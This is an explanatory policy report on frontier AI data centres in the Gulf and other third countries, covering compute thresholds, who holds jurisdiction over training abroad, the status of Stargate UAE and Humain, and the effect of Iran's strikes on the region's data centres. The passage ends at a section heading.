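# Frontier AI training compute in third countries and the reach of safety governance

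## What is the worry about training frontier AI abroad?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Companies train them in data centres that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. American companies design almost all of those chips, and most of the leading developers are American too. Since 2025 the US government has agreed to let Gulf states, above all the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, buy very large numbers of advanced chips and house them on their own soil. If an American or Emirati company trains its next model in Abu Dhabi, it is not obvious which government can require anyone to test the model, report on it or stop it.

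### Training runs and the 10^26 line

A model's parameters are a very large set of numbers. To train the model, a developer feeds data through them and adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs improve. The result is a file of those numbers, called the weights. Training is expensive because of the arithmetic it requires. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

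Unlike FLOP, FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020 that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 10,000 A100s for a year, even with no idle time.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold into American policy in October 2023. A developer planning a larger run had to notify the federal government, describe how it protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold. So did the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Trump administration rescinded before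 it took effect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) discusses the framework alongside the European Union's AI Act, which uses a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

Training compute is useful to regulators who want to find risky models early, because developers can estimate it from their plans, before there is a model to test. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and large training runs cost more than small firms and universities can afford, which keeps them out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a final training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) uses a rounder figure of $100 million. Heim and Koessler still call compute a very crude proxy for risk, and want it used only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look.

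A training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP becomes outdated quickly. In July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it. A year later xAI released Grok 4, whose training compute the research group Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025). Some strong models also fall well below the threshold. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

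The 10^26 FLOP figure measures the size of a training run, which is the same in Texas and Abu Dhabi. But someone has to calculate it honestly, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither the EU Act nor the former American order provided an independent technical way to check the figure a developer reports or to detect a run that the developer has split across reporting boundaries. The order also required companies to report clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that speed, running at full capacity, would perform 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or less than twelve days.

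### Training and inference

Inference means running a finished model to answer queries or do tasks. Users notice delay, so companies like to run inference near them. No users are waiting during training, so a developer can train a model anywhere it can get electricity and permission.

The kind of influence a host state has depends on which chips it hosts. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) surveyed six large cloud companies in October 2023. Outside the United States and China, it found 15 countries hosting chips suited to training. Their governments can intervene before a model is trained, for example by demanding an audit of the data and algorithms. Another 13 countries had only older chips, better suited to inference, and their governments can decide which models run on their soil. The UAE was in neither group, because the survey found no AI chips in its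 three cloud regions.

The official account suggests that the UAE is building mainly for inference. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi as a regional platform for serving the nearly half of humanity that lives within 3,200 kilometres. But Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* quotes an unnamed administration official who thought the deal could put the most powerful training facility of 2029 in the UAE. Both accounts can be right, since the same chips can often be used for either training or inference. Developers also run a good deal of inference for research, so a campus that never hosts a full training run may still help produce the next model.

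### The parties to a data centre

A data centre can be in one country while the companies that own and use its chips come from others, though people often call it "American" or "Emirati" as if it had a single nationality. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* records that Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them at that site, which is under construction in the United States. Both companies are American, so the distinction doesn't matter there, but it can matter a great deal abroad. In the following invented case, every party comes from a different country.

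| Party | What it does | Nationality in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Governs the land, the power supply and the courts | Oman |
| Owner | Pays for the building and the chips and holds title to them | Kuwaiti investment fund |
| Operator | Runs the machines and sells computing from them | French cloud company |
| Chip supplier | Designs and sells the chips | American company |
| Customer | Signs the contract with the operator | Singaporean reseller |
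| Developer | Trains the model | Canadian start-up |

Oman has authority because the machines are on its territory. France and Canada have some because a state may regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) calls such a legal ground a jurisdictional hook. The United States, whose safety rules people usually have in mind, has one obvious hook here, its export controls on the chips. If the operator were Microsoft, or the developer were OpenAI, the United States could also regulate that company as its own national. Another difficulty is that the French operator may know the reseller's name but nothing about the start-up.

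### What there is to escape

"Safety governance" covers measures that differ greatly in force. Binding law is the strongest. The EU AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the weights. Safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test advanced models, often because the developer has agreed to give them access. Voluntary commitments are promises that companies make to governments or to the public. Developers also have their own rules about which tests they run and what results would make them hold a model back.

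Much of this is not legally binding in the United States. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, was still urging the federal government to make testing for the gravest risks mandatory. So a developer might avoid little federal safety law by training abroad. The United States stands to lose informal access and the ability to make stricter laws effective if it passes them later.

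### The worry as its holders put it

In 2024 Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher at the Special Competitive Studies Project, told the news outlet Transformer that the more compute a country has outside its borders, the less it can affect whether people use that compute responsibly. American companies were looking abroad because power was short at home. One forecast in the article was that the world's AI data centres would need 130 more gigawatts by 2030, while American generation would grow by 30. Gulf states could build power plants quickly and had money to spend. On this account, a country that hosts the chips also gains influence over safety regulation, copyright policy and who may use the machines. Washington's one remaining tool is its power to block chip exports or attach conditions to them.

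Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026) makes two further arguments. One is that a data centre operates under local law, and the host government, even a close ally, may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. The paper is about national security, but the argument also applies to safety. A host with such powers could forbid an operator to share records with a foreign safety institute, or order it to keep running a cluster that another government wanted to pause.

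The other argument concerns long-term dependency. Data centres are expensive and slow to replace, so if a large part of the American AI industry came to rely on sites abroad, the host states would have leverage over Washington in a dispute. Brookings compares this, with reservations, to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips. Just Security had already described how, if relations soured or AI became important enough, a host might freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers, or try to seize the chips. The United States could respond by withholding export licences for new chips. That threat would give it less leverage over chips already installed, but chips date quickly, and a host that wants to stay near the frontier will soon need more.

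Brookings does not say how likely these risks are. Its paper begins a nine-month project, funded by Google.org, that is meant to find out. Brookings also states that none of the risks necessarily makes foreign hosting unacceptable.

### Two replies

One reply is that laws and contracts can still bind a developer that trains abroad. If an American company trains a model in Abu Dhabi, its executives, bank accounts and most of its staff remain within reach of American courts, so a statute could require developers to test models above a certain size wherever they train them. The CLOUD Act of 2018 already lets American law enforcement demand data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. The EU can also set terms for any developer that wants access to its large market. Contracts can fill some of the gaps. The American and Emirati governments said in 2025 that the Abu Dhabi campus would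 serve American cloud companies and other approved providers, and that they would strengthen the checks on who gets access.

The best numbers for this reply come from Richardson and colleagues, who catalogued 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48 percent of them by investment value, and 56 percent of those with a reported AI purpose. If 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, American law could reach about 76 percent of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

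That figure is uncertain. The calculation uses money as a proxy for computing power, the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value, and they stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the big Gulf deals. A hook is also only a claim, which Richardson and colleagues expect the United States would have to negotiate with host governments. Lehdonvirta and colleagues regard territory as the most enforceable form of jurisdiction. Still, the reply seems largely right about who is legally answerable when an American developer uses an American-operated site. It is much weaker when the developer is Emirati or Saudi.

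The other reply is that exporting American technology extends American influence. Egan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, makes the strongest version of this argument. Whoever supplies the world's AI computing can write the acceptable-use policies, security requirements and monitoring rules, and customers who have built on one supplier's equipment rarely switch. If the United States refuses to supply them, China may do so instead. Egan's example is Huawei, which had spread its 5G equipment across much of the world before Washington organised a response, and which still accounts for 30 percent of telecommunications equipment worldwide. Even products that American firms market as "sovereign" AI often change the form of a country's dependence on them without ending it, according to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*.

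China looked like a weak alternative supplier when the Gulf deals were struck. Just Security noted that Huawei's first planned deployment of AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 chips, while the reported terms for the UAE allowed 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. But Egan does not want frontier training in the Gulf. She proposes keeping it in the United States and its closest allies and selling everyone else computing below that level. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly wants a coalition of democracies to pool their power supply, capital and supply chains, so that AI develops under democratic rules. Egan's case for influence through exports is therefore a good argument for American data centres abroad, but not for training the most advanced models in them.

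### What would decide between them

Egan and Brookings agree that data centres create dependence, but they disagree about who depends on whom. The answer varies from case to case, depending on how many chips arrive, who owns and operates them, and how soon the host needs the next shipment. In the UAE, even the number of chips is unsettled, because the country is revising its plans for the Abu Dhabi campus after Iranian attacks in the region, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, September 2026).

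The legal reply to this worry depends on other facts. Will anyone train a frontier model in the Gulf, or only run finished ones there? Does a safety law apply to a developer because of its nationality, where it sells, or where the computers are? Can a safety institute do its work on a model whose weights are stored in another country? If the developer is from the Gulf, does the US government have enough leverage through the chip supplier and the operator, and would the host country's regulators provide any oversight where it does not? If governments agree to limit the largest training runs, would a state with several gigawatts of chips on its territory accept the limit?

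## What is being built in the Gulf and elsewhere?

Whether frontier training in the Gulf could escape American oversight depends first on how many chips the region has. Governments and companies have announced far more capacity than they have built. The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi planned for five gigawatts. In late 2026, about 200 megawatts of it was close to opening, but the best public estimate was that none was running yet.

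Announced figures in gigawatts are hard to compare, partly because they can cover either the computing equipment alone (IT power) or the whole site, including cooling. For one Texas site, the data centre company Vantage reports 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives about 2 gigawatts for the whole facility, because the summers are hot and the cooling system uses a lot of electricity. Newer chips also do more work per watt. Epoch AI therefore converts each site's computing capacity into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) that would do the same work.

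### Stargate UAE

The American and Emirati governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus on 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit. A week later, six companies announced its first cluster, a one-gigawatt project called Stargate UAE. Stargate is a joint venture of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and had previously planned sites only in the United States.

According to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), a release on the Emirati president's website, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 would build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems. SoftBank was also a partner, but the release does not specify its role. Cisco signed a memorandum of understanding to provide networking and security equipment (Cisco, 2025). Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is the site's developer.

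The companies did not say who would own the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user. If Epoch AI is right, American companies will run chips in Abu Dhabi that belong to an Emirati company, whereas an American company owns the chips at Stargate New Mexico. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the owner and the host state would be nearly the same party.

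OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the deal as a pair of investments, with Emirati money also going into Stargate sites in the United States. Under the deal, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, The Straits Times reported.

The table divides the campus into the parts that are at different stages. The computing figures come from Epoch AI's projections.

| Part of the campus | Power | H100 equivalents | State in late 2026 |
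|---|---|---|---|
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | 253,000 | Two buildings, due to open in December 2026 |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 MW | About 1.8 million | Projected for January 2028; no clear sign of construction in the last satellite image, from November 2025 |
| Rest of the campus | 4 GW | No estimate | Planned; layout under review |

The second row has four times the power of the first but seven times the computing capacity, because Epoch AI expects the later buildings to hold more efficient chips. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the whole one-gigawatt cluster at $37.9 billion, while press reports usually give $30 billion.

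### Is the first phase running?

The first phase of Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, has probably not opened yet, or has only just opened. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reported that Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala, promised in December 2025 that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. By June 2026 the date had slipped to before the end of the year, according to *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (TradeArabia, 2026). On 23 November Epoch AI still listed the site's current power as zero and projected an opening on 1 December. There was no public report of an opening in the first days of December.

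Epoch AI's figure of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because its newest satellite image of the site dates from 16 November 2025, when the two buildings were partly finished. Epoch AI inferred the December 2026 opening date from a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which is running more than a year late. In the 2025 image, the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster, so Epoch AI expects both sites to be ready at about the same time.

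Some OpenAI models already run in the UAE. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Abu Dhabi's government was using them, on chips in Emirati data centres, to check food import applications against its regulations. The service could run on a few chips in an ordinary data centre, so it doesn't show that Stargate UAE has opened. Khazna alone had nearly 450 megawatts of data centre capacity in May 2025, according to The National (2025), but very little of that capacity can have held advanced AI chips, since seven months later Al Mubarak put the country's stock of them at "a couple of thousand".

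The buildings will also need chips, and in November 2025 the US government allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. A GB300 is roughly equivalent to two and a half H100s, so Epoch AI's figure for the first phase corresponds to about 100,000 GB300s. The approval would supply around a third of that number. Epoch AI interprets reported export agreements as allowing 100,000 advanced chips a year to go to G42, Oracle or both, which would be enough to fill the first phase.

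The January 2028 date for the full gigawatt is even less certain. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, eight more buildings start at the same time in December 2025 and finish by the third quarter of 2027. Its median estimate adds a few months because builders usually stagger such work. The estimate is based only on construction times, and the Gulf has since been through a war. G42 said in October 2025 that the build would take three years, which would put completion in late 2028.

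The other four gigawatts have prospective partners but little else. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42 was in advanced talks in October 2025 with Google, Microsoft and three chip companies (AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm). Supplying the electricity alone would be a large undertaking, since at full capacity the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

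### The Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, its drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and some water damage from firefighting (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). Reuters called the UAE strike the first known military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data centre (The Nation Thailand, *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain service again later that month.

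The damage was lasting. At first AWS said recovery in the UAE was progressing. By 30 April it expected repairs to take several months, and its status page listed 31 disrupted services, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). In September AWS gave up trying to restore the data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

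AWS splits each region into at least three zones, some distance apart, so that the others can take over if one fails. That design works well for a fire or a power cut, but a military campaign can hit several zones in the same week. Fences, guards and cameras keep out intruders but not drones. Cloud customers could move their work to another country, and AWS advised them to. The owner of a large AI cluster can't do the same, because the chips themselves are scarce.

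In April Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps released a video threatening Stargate UAE with "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States carried out its threats to attack Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The Guards had also published a list of 18 technology companies they considered legitimate targets. It included four of the project's partners, Cisco, Oracle, Nvidia and G42, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). The video included a map, and two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked.

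The UAE has since reconsidered the layout of the campus. Six people familiar with the matter described the review to Reuters, in the September report carried by The Straits Times. Four of them said the single 26-square-kilometre site would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains in the north and north-east. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a decision, or how the changes would affect cost and timing.

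G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review for security and resilience. This is compatible with what the sources said, since two of them expected the first phase to go ahead at its current site with some added protection, and only the later phases to move. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah also reported, in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), that work in Abu Dhabi had continued through the war, after measures to protect the workers.

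The war has not stopped the project, but it has made the later gigawatts of capacity less certain and may make them harder to see. Outsiders now estimate the size of AI data centres largely from satellite images of roofs, cooling equipment and substations. Several scattered sites, some underground, would be much harder to measure this way than one campus in flat desert.

### Humain in Saudi Arabia

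Saudi Arabia's main builder is Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. When the company launched in May 2025, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, gave a target of 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts, more than the entire Abu Dhabi campus, about four years later. Most of this capacity is therefore planned for the 2030s, several generations of chips from now.

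The specific projects are much smaller. Humain and Nvidia announced in May 2025 that they would build up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300 chips. An 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia chips is little more than one percent of the six-gigawatt plan. In November 2025 Humain and xAI announced a data centre of about 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia. This is the Saudi plan most relevant to oversight, because xAI (now part of SpaceX) trains frontier models and the site would be far larger than a regional cloud service needs.

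Financing has begun to follow the announcements. Al-Eqtisadiah reported in early September 2026 that Humain was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and international investors, and loans for chips and for the grid followed in November. At about $38 million a megawatt, Epoch AI's estimate for the first phase in Abu Dhabi, $2.5 billion would pay for about 66 megawatts. With borrowing, Humain could build several times that capacity, but six gigawatts at the same price would cost about $230 billion. Humain says it is on schedule despite the war, but the schedule runs into the 2030s, so being on time in 2026 is weak evidence that the rest will be. Progress on the first few hundred megawatts will be better evidence.

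### Other third countries

Countries outside the Gulf also have large plans. The table lists one prominent project in each of five of them, at the size its backers originally announced. Partners, sizes and dates may have changed since, and none of the figures measures running capacity.

| Country | Project | Announced size | Date announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Campus near Paris, by the Emirati fund MGX, the French state bank Bpifrance, the developer Mistral AI and Nvidia | 1.4 GW | May 2025 |
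| India | Google's AI hub in Visakhapatnam | About 1 GW, for $15 billion over five years | October 2025 |
| Malaysia | Data centre park in Johor with Nvidia systems, by the utility group YTL | Up to 500 MW | December 2023 |
| Norway | Stargate Norway near Narvik, by the cloud company Nscale and the investor Aker, for OpenAI | 230 MW, with a further 290 MW possible | July 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Stargate UK, by Nscale, Nvidia and OpenAI | 8,000 chips, rising to 31,000 | September 2025 |

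Only the French and Indian plans are on the scale of Stargate UAE as a whole. Stargate UK at its full size would have about a third as many chips as the first phase of Stargate UAE. Abu Dhabi is also investing in the French data centre, though it will have no territorial claim on it.

The table counts only flagship projects, so it leaves out the many medium-sized sites that cloud companies have in these countries and in others, such as Japan, Australia and Canada.

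### How this compares with the United States

The largest AI data centre in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimated its IT power at 946 megawatts in September 2026. The first phase in Abu Dhabi would have about a fifth of that. The full Stargate UAE cluster would roughly match Colossus 2's power, but not before 2028, when there should be bigger American sites. Epoch AI projects that at the end of 2028 the Shackelford County site in Texas will have 4.2 million H100 equivalents and Stargate New Mexico will have 5.1 million. Stargate UAE would have 2 million.

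These are projections too. The Shackelford County site had no capacity running when Epoch AI surveyed it, and OpenAI has dropped a plan to expand its existing site at Abilene, also in Texas, to 2.1 gigawatts. American announcements deserve some of the same doubt as Emirati ones, although the United States already has very large sites in operation.

Estimates of each country's share of world AI compute are rough. A 2025 study led by Konstantin Pilz looked at some 500 AI supercomputers and placed about 75 percent of their performance in the United States and 15 percent in China, which left about 10 percent for all other countries. But the study covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and it may have missed smaller and less public sites. By July 2026 Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 very large data centres, open or under construction, of which three were in China and most were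 in the United States. Together they represented about 12 million H100 equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's AI compute, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute was therefore in data centres that the tracker doesn't cover.

The first phase of Stargate UAE would be 0.6 to 1.3 percent of the world's stock of AI chips, depending on the estimate of that stock. Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, which gives the higher share. Liang's figures imply a total of about 44 million by July 2026, which gives the lower share but seems high after only half a year. If the stock doubled each year from 20 million, it would reach 80 million by the end of 2027, and the full one-gigawatt cluster would then be about 2.5 percent of it.

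With shares of that size, the Gulf will have a small part of the world's AI compute for the next two years, even if every project opens on schedule. But a training run needs one big cluster, so the size of a single site matters more for training than a country's share. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the chips at Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi are about as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the site's first 200 megawatts will have roughly three times as much computing power as Horinger.

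## Could frontier models be trained there, and would developers do it?

The first 200 megawatts of capacity in Abu Dhabi could perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in less than three weeks. But frontier training runs now exceed that threshold, and the same cluster might need well over a year to match the largest runs of late 2026. American developers also have good reasons to keep those runs in the United States, though weaker reasons to keep the rest of model development there. Chinese developers have already trained models abroad because they couldn't get the chips any other way.

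### From megawatts to training compute

Dividing a site's power by the power per chip gives the number of chips it can run. Multiplying that number by the useful speed of each chip gives the site's total useful speed, and dividing the size of the training run by that speed gives the training time.

The power per chip has to cover cooling, networking and ordinary processors as well as the AI chip. For the first phase of Stargate UAE, Epoch AI estimates about 100,000 GB300s on 200 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts each. Humain's latest plan in Saudi Arabia would put about 27,000 chips on 84 megawatts, or 3.1 kilowatts each, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The plan mixes two generations of Nvidia chips, at about 2.3 kilowatts for each B300 and 3.3 for each of the newer Vera Rubin chips. At 2 to 3.1 kilowatts each, 200 megawatts would support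 between 64,500 and 100,000 chips.

American export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives one threshold in the newest rule as 12 million TPP, and Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, equates that with about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. A B200 therefore scores about 36,400. With 16-bit numbers, its peak speed is 2.3 × 10^15 operations per second, and an H100's is 1.0 × 10^15.

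No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Large runs commonly achieve 30 to 50 percent of it. A useful speed of 10^15 operations a second would be 44 percent of the peak for a B200 and about 40 percent for a GB300, so it is a reasonable working figure. The rest is arithmetic:

- 100,000 chips × 10^15 = 10^20 operations a second. 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1 million seconds, or about 12 days.
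- 64,500 chips × 10^15 = 6.45 × 10^19 operations a second. 10^26 ÷ (6.45 × 10^19) = 1.55 million seconds, or about 18 days.

A one-gigawatt cluster of the same chips would take a fifth as long, between 2.3 and 3.6 days.

The 18-day figure is probably an overestimate, since it combines the power needs of Vera Rubin chips with the speed of older ones. Even a cluster of much older chips would do almost as well. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that Colossus 1, xAI's first big cluster in Memphis, has about 230,000 chips on roughly 300 megawatts, an average of 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Most of the chips are H100s or the similar H200s. At that rate, 200 megawatts would power about 153,000 H100s, which would reach 10^26 FLOP in 19 days if they ran at 40 percent of their peak speed.

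### Comparison with actual frontier runs

The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a little below the figure Egan cited. The first phase in Abu Dhabi could repeat that run in two to three months. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth has continued, the largest run of December 2026 would use about ten times as much compute as Grok 4, or 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

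| Cluster | Chips | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | Time for 5 × 10^27 FLOP (trend for December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 64,500 to 100,000 | 12 to 18 days | 58 to 90 days | 1.6 to 2.5 years |
| 1 GW | 323,000 to 500,000 | 2.3 to 3.6 days | 12 to 18 days | 4 to 6 months |

The last column is a guess and may be too high. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Developers may have stopped publishing enough information to estimate the size of later runs, or growth may have slowed.

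If the trend has held, the first phase is too small for a leading run, because training would take two years and newer chips and methods would overtake the model. The full gigawatt would be big enough by the standards of late 2026, but it isn't due until 2028, when the trend would put the largest runs near 3 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of that size would take the cluster more than a year, even with the more efficient chips that Epoch AI expects there. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be able to do more than 225 runs the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, each month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the full Stargate UAE cluster could do about 100 a month.

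A developer could also spread one run over several sites. Google already trains across data centres, as Ontiveros and colleagues note, and Epoch AI suggests that others may do the same if they can't keep lengthening their runs. Abu Dhabi could then supply part of a run too large for it to host alone. If the UAE splits up the campus, a developer that wanted the whole gigawatt for one run would have to link the sites.

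### Why a developer might train abroad

The usual reason for building abroad is electricity, since a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States. Yet Brookings notes that the United States still has one of the fastest times to power in the world, partly because developers build their own generators beside their data centres. Those projects need gas turbines, which are in short supply. xAI built its Memphis cluster in 122 days, while the first phase in Abu Dhabi has taken more than eighteen months since its announcement. The Gulf may be faster at the scale of several gigawatts, but its largest project doesn't show that so far.

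Local opposition in the United States could become a stronger reason to train overseas. Residents object that data centres use a lot of electricity and water, raise power prices and bring few jobs. Some American counties already have moratoriums on new data centres, and bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing in some states with support from both parties, according to Brookings. Some governors are also turning to new taxes on data centres' energy use. A company facing a slow grid connection can build its own power plant, but that wouldn't exempt it from a moratorium. It could still build in another American state, so moratoriums would push training overseas only if they spread widely.

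Gulf states also have capital, which frontier developers need in very large amounts. In November 2026, regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). This capital is a limited reason to train in the Gulf, because an Emirati fund can also pay for a data centre in Texas, and the Stargate UAE deal included investment in American sites. An investor can ask for local data centres in return, but a developer could use them to serve users rather than to train models.

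### Why it might keep training at home

A training cluster abroad puts many valuable assets in one place. Brookings lists the chips, training data, proprietary software and weights, and names foreign intelligence services and insiders among the threats. War is a further risk, which no contract with the host can remove. Even expensive defences may not stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so if they kept those copies elsewhere, they might lose only a few days of work in an attack. Replacing the cluster would be much harder, because they would need scarce chips and, for any site in the Gulf, new American export licences. A developer that planned to train a series of models there would need this approval for each new generation of chips, but would not need it at home.

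Developers also like to keep their research in one place. A final training run follows many smaller experiments, which share data, software and staff with it. The leading companies already have most of the machines for this work elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Based on Epoch AI's count of the chips sold by then, that would equal 2 to 3 million H100s. The first phase in Abu Dhabi would have the equivalent of 253,000, about a tenth as many. OpenAI would gain little by sending its most valuable run to such a small part of its computing, in a region that Iran attacked this year.

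An American developer is more likely to use a Gulf site to serve customers and run some of its research than to train its flagship model there. A severe shortage of power or permits in the United States could change that.

### What is known of actual use in the Gulf

The reported uses fit that expectation. OpenAI's service for Abu Dhabi's government runs finished models on chips inside the UAE. Stanciuc describes two further agreements from November 2026, which also concern the use of models. In one, the sovereign investor Mubadala will use OpenAI's models to analyse investments. In the other, the G42 subsidiary Inception42 will spend five years bringing them to government, businesses and schools. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, also describes the planned campus in terms of services, and has presented AI services as a possible export industry for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief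 Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

None of these reports describes frontier training, and the UAE had so few chips that such training there before 2026 is very unlikely. Even if the couple of thousand advanced chips that Al Mubarak counted in December 2025 had all been the newest kind and had been used for a single run, they would have needed about nineteen months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

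It is harder to be sure about 2026, because more chips have received export approval since then, developers seldom publish where they train models, and cloud operators seldom describe their customers' work. But Stargate UAE, the cluster best suited to a frontier training run, was still not operating in late November, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

The next case to watch may be in Saudi Arabia. Of the 84 megawatts in Humain's plan, 50 are for an American customer that EconoTimes does not name and whose purpose is not public. The target date for those 50 megawatts is June 2027, subject to a final agreement. They would support about 15,000 Vera Rubin chips. Even at a cautious speed of 10^15 useful operations a second each, the chips could reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in eleven weeks. Repeating a run the size of Grok 4 would take slightly more than a year, so the customer could not produce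 a leading model there by ordinary training alone.

### When inference is part of training

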